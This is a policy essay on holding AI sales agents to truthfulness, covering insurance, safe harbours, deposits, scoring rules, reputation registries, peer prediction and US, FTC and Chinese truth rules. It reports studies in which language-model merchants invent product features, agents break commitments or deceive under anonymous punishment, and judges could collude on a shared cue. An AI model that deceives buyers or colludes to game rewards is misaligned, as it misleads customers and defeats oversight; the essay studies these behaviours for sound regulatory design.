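Other insurers are selling AI cover. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that Cowbell plans to start selling a policy on 1 January 2027 for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. The policy would cover inaccurate outputs and agents that exceed their authority. Leading cyber insurers have also added AI to their policies, but often with low limits. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million programme that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim.

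According to Bloomberg Law, some of these policies cover only a model that the customer has declared, used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. That exclusion could apply to almost any agent built on a large language model.

Insurers worry most about many claims from a single cause. An Aon executive told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a fault in one widely used model. The same risk limits how well compulsory insurance can work for sales agents. If 10,000 shops use the same model and it starts to exaggerate, their insurers may all have to pay at once. Insurers would have to limit how many clients used one model, or require its developer to carry some of the risk.

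Before setting the terms of an AI policy, insurers often simulate how frequently the system makes mistakes, a process Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit. Compulsory insurance needs this kind of information to encourage greater care. But if no insurer will cover an AI sales agent at an affordable price, requiring insurance amounts to a ban, even for shops whose agents are truthful.

### When a safe harbour helps

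A certificate could also lower a company's penalties directly. Suppose a lie earns $40 and adjudicators penalise 2% of lies and 0.5% of true statements, so the minimum penalty that deters lying is $2,667. If certified sellers pay half, lying raises their expected penalty by only about $20, and they can profit from it. The regulator could double the full penalty to deter them, but an uncertified honest seller would then pay an average of about $27 in penalties per statement.

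A better use of the certificate would be to prevent wrongful penalties. An adjudicator could give certified sellers a second review before penalising them, since a seller's good test result makes it more likely that a complaint against them is mistaken. If the review overturns 80% of wrongful penalties and 10% of deserved ones, as in the earlier example, the penalty can stay at $2,667. An honest certified seller's expected loss falls from about $13 to less than $3 per statement, while the extra expected cost of lying rises from $40 to about $45. This safe harbour strengthens the incentive to tell the truth and gives honest sellers a reason to get certified.

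*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) makes a broader argument for safe harbours. When courts make errors, the threat of unpredictable lawsuits can discourage companies from doing things that benefit society more than they benefit the companies. A regulator can reduce this risk by setting a standard in advance. The paper concludes that meeting the standard should sometimes remove liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. A medical assistant that gives valuable answers for little profit has a stronger claim to such protection than an agent that sells hats.

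Complete immunity removes the incentive to do better than the standard. Suppose one in 1,000 of a certified system's statements is false, each false statement does $10 of harm, and spending another 0.1 cents per statement would cut the rate to one in 10,000. This would prevent 0.9 cents of harm per statement, but a developer with full immunity would gain nothing from it. A developer liable for half of the harm would save 0.45 cents per statement, so it would make the improvement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that the immunity in the original SB 813 would lead to this kind of "check-the-box" approach.

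A safe harbour is also more dangerous when the test is weak or out of date, because every company that passes is then protected from liability for faults the certifier never looked for. The protection should cover only the system and the kinds of claims that the certifier tested. It should exclude deliberate falsehoods and end once the company knows about an error. If the hat shop learns on Monday that its certified agent is exaggerating the hat's protection and lets it continue, the shop should pay the full penalty for every customer who hears the claim on Tuesday.

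## How institutional penalties relate to incentives inside agent protocols

A fine reaches the hat shop weeks or months after its agent has misled a customer, but the rules of the sale itself can allow a faster penalty. Suppose the customer's AI shopping agent asks the shop's agent how much ultraviolet light the hat blocks. The marketplace where the two agents meet could require the shop's agent to put down a deposit with its answer, and give the deposit to the customer if the answer turns out to be false. Protocol-level design builds rules like this into the exchange, so that a truthful message is the sender's best choice.

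### What a listener can learn from a seller

Without such rules, the agents' conversation is cheap talk, in which a false message carries no more penalty than a true one. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) shows how much a listener can learn from such talk. If a seller wants buyers to slightly overrate a hat, no exact claim about its quality is credible, because the seller would exaggerate. At best, the seller can credibly say which range the hat's quality falls into.

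Suppose that hats block anywhere from 0% to 100% of ultraviolet light, with every percentage equally likely, and that the seller wants buyers to overestimate each hat by exactly 10 percentage points. The most informative messages are then "below 30%" and "above 30%", which lead buyers to expect 15% and 65% respectively. The seller of a hat that blocks 30% wants buyers to believe 40%, which is halfway between 15% and 65%, so that seller has no preference between the messages. Sellers of better hats prefer the higher message, and sellers of worse hats prefer the lower one. If the seller wanted an overestimate of 25 points or more, buyers would learn nothing from any message.

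The hat shop is well past that point, since it always wants customers to believe that the hat blocks everything. Customers who understood this would ignore what the agent said about the hat. Many real customers believe the agent, which is why the claim earns $40.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a speaker who bears a cost that grows with the size of the lie. Kartik mentions a random audit followed by a penalty as one source of this cost, so a regulator or an adjudicator can impose it. The cost makes claims more informative without making them accurate.

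In a simplified version of his model, each extra point of protection that buyers believe in raises the price by $1, and exaggerating by x points brings an expected penalty of $0.05 × x². Most sellers then exaggerate by about 10 points. Buyers expect this and subtract 10, so they aren't fooled. But a seller who truthfully said 60% would get the price of a 50% hat, losing $10, while exaggerating by 10 points costs only $5 in expected penalties. Hats that block more than about 84% all claim 100%, the highest possible claim, so buyers can't tell them apart.

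A penalty ten times as large would cut the typical exaggeration to one point. Kartik shows that when the truth carries the lowest penalty and claims have an upper limit, no penalty of this kind makes every seller distinguishable, though a very high one brings claims close to the truth. Small exaggerations persist because the penalty for them is almost zero. A fixed fine for any proven falsehood would in theory deter them, but an evaluator can seldom prove an error of one point.

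Institutions are one source of penalties for lying. A protocol can also penalize it, through scoring rules, stakes, reputation records and comparisons between agents' reports.

### Scoring rules and stakes

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster with no outside interest its highest expected payment when it reports the probability it believes. Under the quadratic, or Brier, rule, an agent loses a share of its stake equal to the squared difference between its reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

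Suppose the shop's agent believes a new hat has a 60% chance of blocking at least 95% of ultraviolet light, but it earns a $40 commission if it reports a 90% chance.

| Report | Loss if the claim is true | Loss if the claim is false | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16% of the stake | 36% of the stake | 24% of the stake |
| 0.9 | 1% of the stake | 81% of the stake | 33% of the stake |

Misreporting costs an extra 9% of the stake, the squared distance between belief and report ((0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09). The lie is therefore profitable at any stake below $40/0.09, or about $444.

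A stake just above $444 wouldn't deter every agent. An agent that is 85% confident in the claim has to exaggerate by only five points to report 90%. Its expected loss is 0.25% of the stake, so deterring it takes a stake of more than $16,000. If the shop instead pays a commission that rises steadily to $40 as the report goes from 60% to 90%, an agent with a $444 stake does best by reporting 75%, which earns it $20 in commission for an expected loss of $10. Kartik's model produces the same gradual exaggeration.

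Even the honest agent expects to lose about $107 of its $444, so the marketplace has to pay a fixed fee for each forecast or honest sellers will leave. The fee doesn't weaken the incentive to report honestly, because the agent receives it whatever it reports.

Somebody also has to find out whether the claim was true. If the marketplace tests one claim in 50 at random, the minimum stake rises from $444 to about $22,000. The scoring that discourages guessing in certification tests uses the same mathematics, but the testers already know the answers.

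A flat stake is simpler. The seller puts down a deposit and forfeits all of it if an arbiter judges the claim false. In the deterrence condition, the deposit is a fine paid in advance, so an owner can't escape it by emptying the company's bank account.

However, deposits tie up money even when nobody lies. If the chance of detection is 2%, deterring a lie that earns $40 takes a deposit of more than $2,000. A shop that makes 100 sales a day and must leave each deposit in place for 30 days would have $6 million locked up. If a single $2,000 deposit covered every sale, the shop could mislead 10,000 customers, earn $400,000 and forfeit only $2,000. Raising the chance of detection to 20% would reduce the locked-up money to $600,000.

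The arbiter can also be wrong or dishonest. Some protocols could let other participants vote on disputed claims and reward those who side with the majority. Voters would then have a reason to guess how others will vote instead of paying a laboratory to test the hat.

### Reputation and fresh identities

A public record of past behaviour raises L, the future business that a liar can expect to lose. This works only if the liar can't escape the record by taking a new name, and on the internet a new name is often free. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem in a game where strangers meet in pairs and each can gain by cheating a partner who cooperates. When identities are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because players punish whoever cheated in the previous round. If players can change identities freely, however, a cheat can avoid that punishment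 by returning as a newcomer.

Players can still sustain a good deal of cooperation by treating newcomers badly until they have earned a record. A player who changes names then has to go through the bad treatment again. Friedman and Resnick prove that, with many players and occasional mistakes, no equilibrium sustains substantially more cooperation than this. Honest newcomers are therefore treated badly only because other people can change their names.

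An entry fee lets players trust newcomers at once, but keeps out people who would gain little from taking part. Friedman and Resnick also describe "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, where an issuer gives each person a single pseudonym for each marketplace and uses encryption to keep it separate from the person's real name. For businesses, the identifier would have to attach to the owners, who could otherwise get a new one by setting up a second company.

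L cannot exceed the cost of starting over under a new identity. If the hat shop can replace a ruined identity for $500, including the discounts it has to offer as an unknown seller, exposure costs it at most $500 in future business, however valuable its old rating was.

ERC-8004 is a standard for giving AI agents public records on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can read. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and provides for registries of agents' identities, clients' ratings and independent checks on agents' work. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May. They found no working version of the registry for independent checks, the part most like an adjudicator.

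| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

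An agent's owner isn't allowed to rate it, but can do so by opening another wallet. Reviewers don't have to prove that they used the agent, and at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of transfer that clients typically use to pay agents.

The standard's built-in summary is a plain average of ratings, which can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. On Base, the median agent whose income Xiong and colleagues could trace had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a rating that could drastically raise or lower its score.

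Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first money from a common source. Shared funding doesn't prove fraud, but the largest groups also went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels. ERC-8004's designers warn against using the unfiltered average and expect outside services to sort credible reviewers from fake ones, but Xiong and colleagues say those services don't exist yet.

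The proposed fixes would make false ratings more expensive by tying each rating to a real payment or task, counting wallets with common funding as one reviewer, and replacing averages with medians. Reviewers might also put down a deposit and lose it after a successful dispute. Even with these changes, a dishonest seller might buy an identity with a good record, because an ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer.

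Even honest reviews would help little with the hat, because a customer who can't see ultraviolet light will give five stars to a hat that looks nice.

### Paying agents by comparing their reports

When nobody can check the truth, a protocol can use peer prediction, which pays agents according to how their reports relate to one another. Paying for plain agreement doesn't work, because a judge that recognises an answer as wrong can earn more by agreeing with a partner that calls it right (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*).

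Chen and colleagues instead have several language models judge a batch of answers, and pay each pair according to the pattern of their verdicts. Suppose two judges review ten answers, both saying "right" on four and "wrong" on four, and splitting on the other two, once each way. The determinant of that two-by-two table is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15. If both judges say "right" every time, it is 10 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0. The payment is the product of the determinants from two separate batches, so judges who always say "right" earn nothing. Chen and colleagues report that their full method improved accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods on several sets of test questions.

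The guarantee depends on each judge basing its verdicts on its own assessment of the answers. Suppose the two judges agree to say "right" whenever an answer has an even number of words. With five such answers in a batch of ten, the determinant is 5 × 5 = 25, so colluding earns a higher reward than judging honestly but imperfectly. Copies of the same model could settle on a cue like this without any agreement, which is a good reason to use different models, as Chen and colleagues did. A judge that reverses every verdict also earns the same reward as an honest one, because both determinants change sign and their product stays the same.

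*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) rewards an agent for helping a separate "expert" model predict what another agent will say. The expert estimates the probability of the second agent's answer, then estimates it again after reading the first agent's answer. The first agent's reward is the natural logarithm of the new probability minus that of the old one, so a rise from 50% to 80% earns it 0.47 and a fall from 50% to 20% loses it 0.92.

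In Qiu and colleagues' model, honest reporting is an equilibrium when all the agents start with the same beliefs about how their answers are related: no agent gains by being the only one to change its answer. Agents don't earn a higher reward in any other equilibrium. Real agents start with different beliefs, but Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is still approximately stable if the pool of agents is large and varied enough.

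Peer prediction was also tested in training. Rewards based on an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters restored most of the truthfulness that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost after being trained to deceive. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. These results are encouraging for evaluators who know less than the system they judge.

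But peer prediction rewards honesty, and an honest system can still say false things. If every agent has read the same exaggerated brochure, each expects to earn most by repeating its claims. Agents can also have outside interests that outweigh the reward. The shop's agent will give up a few dollars of peer-prediction payments to earn $40 from a lie. The method therefore suits reviewers and judges, who gain nothing from the sale, better than it suits sellers.

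### What protocols and institutions can each do

| | Rules inside a protocol | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Source of truth | Payment records, other agents' reports or an arbiter named in advance | Laboratory tests, documents and expert panels, with appeals |
| Speed | Seconds, once the outcome is known | Weeks to years |
| Cost per statement | Often under a cent, plus the money tied up in deposits | About $1 for a good AI check, far more for a hearing |
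| Identity | A key or wallet, which may be cheap to replace | A registered company or a named person |
| Reach of the penalty | The deposit and future business on that platform | The company's assets, and sometimes its managers |
| True but misleading statements | Usually no penalty | A penalty is possible if customers drew a false conclusion |

The last row follows from the distinction between lying and deception in *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019). Lying depends on a message's accepted meaning and deception on how the audience interprets it, so a speaker can deceive without lying. A program can compare "blocks 95%" with a test result, but if the agent says the hat is popular with lifeguards, somebody has to find out what customers took that to mean.

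The strengths are complementary, so a marketplace and an adjudicator could divide the work. The shop's agent signs each claim it makes, and the marketplace locks a deposit. If a customer challenges a claim, the signed log shows exactly what the agent said, so the adjudicator has to decide only how much ultraviolet light the hat blocks and whether the agent should have known. A ruling for the customer can release the deposit to them automatically, which makes it worthwhile to pursue a $40 complaint that nobody would take to court.

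If the shop has misled 10,000 people and the deposits cover only 50, the marketplace can't do any more, but a court can still take money from the shop's bank account. This requires the signature to be traceable to a legal person. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a study of payments between AI agents, argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, software version, wallet, permitted tasks and past behaviour. The operator matters most to a court, and an adjudicator could use the software version to identify which system to rerun.

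Automatic payment enforces wrong rulings as quickly as right ones, so larger sums should still wait until any appeal is decided. Small disputes would also need a cheap adjudicator. Evans and colleagues suggest that truthful AI systems could one day broker deals as trusted third parties, and settling a dispute over a hat would be a smaller task of the same kind.

### Truth bounties

*Truth Bounties* (Arbel and Gilbert, 2024) combines a stake with a tribunal. A speaker voluntarily attaches money to a statement, and anyone can claim the money by proving to private arbitrators that the statement is false. Readers can see whether a statement has a bounty, whether anyone has challenged it and whether the challenge succeeded.

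Suppose the hat shop stakes $10,000 on its ultraviolet claim. Like a bounty from an adjudicator, the stake makes it worthwhile for strangers to pay for a laboratory test. It also lets a truthful shop distinguish itself, because the shop puts up its own money and expects to get it back.

A large seller could still profit from lying. At $40 per customer, the shop recovers the $10,000 after 250 sales, and a lie may sell more hats when it is backed by money. A commentary from the think tank AEI concedes that listeners may at first find a falsely guaranteed claim more credible. The bounty should therefore grow with sales, or a successful challenge should also entitle every earlier buyer to a refund.

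According to another AEI commentary, ordinary people probably won't apply a lawyer's standards of evidence, and many will probably see the arbiters as one more elite trying to define fake news. Retired judges would be credible but expensive, and any arbiter could be pressured. These objections matter much more for political claims than for claims about hats, where both sides can usually accept a laboratory result.

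Arbel and Gilbert set up a non-profit called Pledged to try the idea, according to the University of Virginia School of Law. It planned to put the equivalent of a warranty sticker on websites that promise to tell the truth. The plan alone doesn't show whether enough people would look for the sticker to make the pledge worthwhile.

### Whether a fine changes what a model says

An AI agent owns nothing, so a fine on the shop affects what the agent says only if people at the shop or the developer respond. They have three main options. The developer can retrain the model and penalise false claims. The shop can limit what the agent does, for example by making it refer questions about sun protection to a human. Either company can add a filter that blocks any claim the product file doesn't support.

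For facts such as prices and test results, a filter is probably the quickest and most reliable response if the product file is right. Retraining can address statements that no file covers, but it works only as well as the auditor detects falsehoods. When Wei and colleagues penalised forbidden tactics in training, they reduced coercion more easily than distortion of the facts.

Even if the fine exceeds the profit from lying, it may not change the model's behavior. The shop usually can't retrain a model that belongs to the developer, and the developer may never hear about a fine on one small client. A fine can also arrive after the developer has replaced the model, with nobody checking whether the new one has the same fault.

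A marketplace could try to penalise the agent directly instead of people. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, using a simulated market based on real product catalogues. Four language models acted as merchants and wrote competing listings. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the product features the merchants added were not supported by the full product record, even though the merchants had instructions to be honest.

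AI buyers offered little protection against false listings. Even the most sceptical of the four preferred a listing with one invented feature to the honest listing 80% of the time.

The simulated marketplace couldn't check the listings, so it lowered a merchant's star rating according to customers' complaints. The reduction was

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the complaint rate, r the merchant's current reputation from 0 to 1, and c the overall severity. The marketplace forgives complaints up to the level τ, because some satisfied customers complain by mistake. The term λr makes the penalty harsher for trusted merchants, on the assumption that customers check their claims less. With λ at 3.6, a top-rated merchant loses 4.6 times as much reputation per excess complaint as one with no reputation at all.

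Forgiving the background complaints let honest merchants keep all their sales, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty. The right value of λ is less certain, because Yang and colleagues had to assume how quickly complaints fall as trust rises.

The merchants could see their ratings, and low ratings cost them sales, but this penalty alone hardly changed how often they invented features. Their behaviour changed when a program added a short note after each fall in the rating. The note reminded the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider its recent actions, but did not mention honesty. When the merchants also kept the lesson in memory, the share of invented features dropped by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that invented most, and by 17 and 34 points in the others.

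Explaining the rule in advance was less effective than the note. When the instructions in every round described how fabrication lowers ratings and sales, the merchants often mentioned this in their reasoning, but about half of the features they added were still made up, compared with 6% to 31% with the note.

The shop therefore has to connect the penalty to the agent's behaviour, and it has a reason to do so only if lying costs more than it earns. A marketplace could make the note a condition of entry. The four models in this study, which included GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were no longer among the strongest when it appeared, so newer models may respond better to a stated rule.

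Yang and colleagues also told the models acting as merchants to lie only as much as the forgiven level of complaints allowed. The models misjudged that limit, invented between 47% and 77% of the features they added, and lost their ratings. A more capable agent might calculate the limit correctly, but in this market it could do little harm that way as long as complaints were informative.

### Experiments with agents that talk to each other

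Models differ widely in how they respond to punishment. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) compared visible, hidden and anonymous punishment in games where agents hold different ranks. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never deceived when punishment was visible, but deceived in 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of cases when it was anonymous. Qwen deceived about 21% of the time under both conditions, and DeepSeek didn't deceive under any of the three. A marketplace that set its penalties by testing Claude could badly misjudge how a seller using Qwen would respond to them.

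The same model can also behave very differently from one exchange to the next. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents made commitments in repeated games and could then break them. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every commitment across 1,000 trials of Weakest Link but broke 61.9% of its commitments in Volunteer. A plausible explanation from cheap-talk theory is that players communicate more honestly when their interests are closer. In a typical weakest-link game, everyone does badly if one player contributes too little, so the players' interests are close. In a volunteer game, each player would rather let somebody else make the sacrifice.

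When the agents broke a commitment, their private plans usually showed that they already intended to break it, so an adjudicator with access to those plans would have good evidence of deliberate falsehood. A clean record in one protocol is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in another, so a certificate should name the kind of exchange in which the certifier tested the agent.

A group of agents can get good results even when its members lie. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) put agents in a game about preserving a shared environment. The survival rate rose from a baseline of 26% to 32% when agents could remember one another's reputations, to 40% when they were allowed to lie, and to 47% with both. Allowing lies also led to more attacks. Marketplace operators who judge their rules only by overall results could therefore end up encouraging deception.

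Honest messages can fail too if the listener has no reason to believe them. In *Four Bridges* (2026), some agents knew which room was deadly and could warn the others, mislead them or steer them elsewhere without saying why. At least one uninformed agent entered the deadly room in 94% of all runs. Unless the informed agents fully disclosed what they knew, the rate was about as high when they behaved honestly as when they deceived. Some agents openly doubted the honest warnings they received.

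A penalty for lying helps these listeners only if they know about it. If a customer's agent can see a $2,000 deposit backing the shop's answer, or a signed test result from a laboratory, it has a reason to believe a true claim that it would otherwise discount along with the false ones.

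## Preventing political control and needless silence

A body that can fine a shop for its AI agent's false claims can also fine it for true ones. Suppose a health minister has told the public that any hat gives enough sun protection, and has also chosen the panel that judges AI statements. A shop's agent correctly tells a customer that one of its hats lets half the ultraviolet light through, so she will need sunscreen too. If the panel sides with the minister, the shop is fined for a true statement. It will probably instruct its agent to stop giving such warnings, and other hat sellers will do the same.

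The risk of political control may be the most serious objection to regulating AI truthfulness. If a government controlled the rules, people would still be free to contradict it, but anyone who relied on AI systems for information would hear only the approved view from them and might never know that something was missing. This censorship would also be easier than censoring newspapers, because a few developers can change what their systems tell hundreds of millions of people, while a newspaper censor would have to watch thousands of writers.

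### How a truth standard goes wrong

Evans and colleagues describe how political control could outlast the people who set it up. Someone appoints sympathetic judges, human or AI, who make biased rulings. Later adjudicators repeat the bias because they follow precedent or use AI judges that the same body once approved as truthful. Errors can also persist without anyone intending it, if a body keeps relying on its old rulings after the evidence has changed.

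The negligence test gives little protection against this. Suppose the panel scores the sunscreen warning at 0.1. If the benchmark systems were trained on the panel's earlier rulings, they might score it at 0.2. Both scores are below a threshold of 0.3, so the true warning would count as a negligent falsehood. To prevent this, the adjudicator needs some benchmark systems from developers that don't train on the panel's rulings.

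Control over what AI systems assert can also spread to what they believe. Evans and colleagues imagine a later rule that requires AI systems to say whatever they are thinking. The truth standard would then apply to the systems' thoughts, and the easiest way to comply would be to train them to hold the approved beliefs. Evans and colleagues also worry that this control could extend to human speech if society came to expect people to have their AI assistants vouch for everything they say.

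Evans and colleagues propose targeting only egregious falsehoods, basing rulings on evidence rather than precedent, and letting systems express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat. The shop's agent could warn the customer that the official panel would probably call its next statement false, and then give her the laboratory's figure. Evans and colleagues would treat a ban on statements with such caveats as a sign that the standard was becoming harmful.

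The exception for caveats needs a limit, because a dishonest shop could also use it. Its agent could say that the panel might disagree but the hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, and some customers would take the panel's disagreement as a recommendation. An adjudicator could refuse the exception when the speaker's own files contradict the claim. This limit would still protect a system that has evidence for an unpopular claim.

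### Truth requirements in US government contracts

The US government has already written truth requirements for the AI it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that developers built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids it to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

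Few people would object to the first principle on its own. But DEI is the only ideology the order names as a threat to truth, and its definition of DEI includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, concepts that social scientists study and debate. An official could regard an accurate summary of that research as truthful or as ideological.

The agency that buys the model decides whether it complies. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), who directs the White House budget office, instructed agencies to collect documents from vendors and let government users report answers that break the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order the vendor then pays for the system's removal. The guidance sets no accuracy threshold and creates no panel to settle disputes. However,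 it leaves out the words "such as DEI" and expires after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

Agencies have applied the principles differently. The Department of Energy (2026) passed them on to its contracting staff in May. New Defense Department guidance gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

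The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has replaced the principles with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). The new contract clause is effective from 19 October 2026. Will (2026) found in *‘Hallelujah’* that some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

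The government's remaining powers are broad. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It may also suspend the model's use at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the problem. An official can therefore act against a model without showing that anything it said was false.

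A company can avoid these requirements by not selling to the federal government, and any buyer needs to be able to reject an inaccurate product. But a developer might change the model everybody uses rather than maintain a separate federal one. No agency appears to have ended a contract over an untruthful or ideological answer by October 2026, though the GSA clause and the Defense Department guidance were only weeks old then.

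### The Federal Trade Commission's draft

Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws could affect private customers too. It gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The FTC responded with a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released for comment in July after a vote of two to none (Federal Trade Commission, 2026). By law the commission has five seats, and one party can hold at most three, so the draft went out without the range of views that this design is supposed to provide.

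In its draft policy statement, the FTC assumes that AI companies have promised their users accurate answers, explicitly or by implication. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company could therefore be deceiving its users if it secretly steers answers towards some other goal, even if a state law made it do so. The FTC's main example is Colorado, whose AI law can make companies liable for discriminatory outcomes. A company can protect itself by disclosing its other goals, but a notice buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

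The draft exempts hallucinations that result from technical limits, so it differs sharply from a standard against negligent falsehoods. A developer could escape blame for careless errors that a competent system would have avoided. Meanwhile, a regulator would investigate whether somebody had deliberately biased an answer, which requires knowing what the answer would have been otherwise.

Mondaq's *Truth Isn't A Factory Setting* argues that no unbiased answer exists, because developers' choices shape a model from the start. This objection is strong for political subjects but matters less for the hat, because a laboratory can measure the ultraviolet light regardless of how the developer trained the model.

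Colorado's law also probably does not force a model to say anything false. If a lender changes its model to reject fewer applicants from one group, anyone with the repayment records can measure whether its forecasts became less accurate. Whether the change was worth some lost accuracy is a question of values, and a regulator that calls one answer "truthful" hides its own value judgment. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC that such state laws threaten free speech but questions the agency's authority and the scope of its plan.

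The draft statement wouldn't have the force of law even if the FTC adopted it. Under the existing ban on deception, the FTC would usually start by ordering a company to stop, and the company could face fines if it broke the order. In mid-September, Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* still described the statement as a proposal.

### Accuracy rules in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer them to the public to take effective steps to make their output more accurate and reliable. The same article requires these companies to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites people to undermine the state. An earlier draft required all generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed.

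The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, leads enforcement. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register. Regulators can order corrections, suspend a service or impose fines under related laws.

Under a technical standard that a national committee published in 2024, for example, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought not to answer, and no more than 5% of a second set, which includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. So a model can't pass by staying silent about politics, and its answers must also be acceptable. For sensitive uses such as medical information, the standard treats content as inaccurate if it seriously conflicts with scientific common sense or mainstream understanding, so a correct new finding could fail that test.

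In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the regulator reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products and removing about 960,000 items of content. The campaign also covered unregistered services and impersonation, so these totals don't measure how often companies were penalized for inaccurate answers.

| Rule | Who decides what is true | Sanction | Enforcement by October 2026 |
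|---|---|---|---|
| US contract rules | The agency that buys the model | Suspension or loss of the contract, plus removal costs | No known termination over an answer |
| FTC draft | The commission, subject to the courts | An order to stop, then fines for breaking it | None, because the draft isn't final |
| China's Interim Measures | The internet regulator and other state bodies | Corrections, suspension or fines | Action against thousands of products, for mixed reasons |

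None of these rules targets only egregious falsehoods. The American rules come closer to Evans and colleagues' other safeguards, because a company can disclose an unpopular aim instead of abandoning it, and the budget office's guidance has an expiry date. American companies can also challenge the government in independent courts.

A few changes of wording and staff could turn a narrowly drafted standard into any of these. A legislature can make that harder by listing in the law the subjects the body may rule on, such as product specifications, prices and refund terms, and by giving the body no power to extend the list.

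### What the courts might allow

In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the US Supreme Court voted 6–3 to strike down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. Xavier Alvarez, who sat on a local water board in California, had falsely claimed the Medal of Honor. Four of the six justices in the majority held that a statement doesn't lose constitutional protection merely because it is false, although the government may punish lies told to obtain money. The other two thought a narrower law might survive. In 2013 Congress passed one that covers only people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

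Alvarez gives the shop little protection because the hat claim is a lie told for money. A law against every negligent falsehood about history or science would be much more vulnerable to a challenge under Alvarez, because it would punish statements without requiring proof of gain or harm. Unlike the medal law, it wouldn't even require that the speaker knew the statements were false.

Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, argue that the FTC may police speech that proposes a sale, but that most AI answers are the developer's own non-commercial speech. They point out that encyclopedias have long promised to be accurate and impartial, yet the FTC never policed the objectivity of their articles. In 2004 its chairman declined to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he would have had to judge the news itself. They also rely on Moody v. NetChoice (2024),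 in which the Supreme Court said government may not "un-bias" private expression.

According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would probably reply that it targets misleading commercial statements and leaves editorial judgment alone. Szóka and colleagues answer that nobody can police a promise of objectivity without deciding what is objective. They are right about political balance, but they accept that the agency could act on advertising claims that are easy to disprove, as it did in the 1960s against a publisher that promised its health book would prevent most diseases. They also accept that AI advice about products can be deceptive when it hides a financial interest, which describes the hat shop's agent fairly well.

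It is still uncertain whether AI output counts as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. One argument against protection is that nobody chose the words or meant to express anything by them. One argument for it is that developers make editorial decisions when they train a system, and another is that users have their own right to receive information.

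If constitutional protection depends on editorial choice, the FTC's draft targets the output most likely to be protected, which is deliberate steering towards a viewpoint. It exempts hallucinations, which have a weaker claim to protection because they express nobody's view. A negligence standard for product claims would be easier to defend on both counts.

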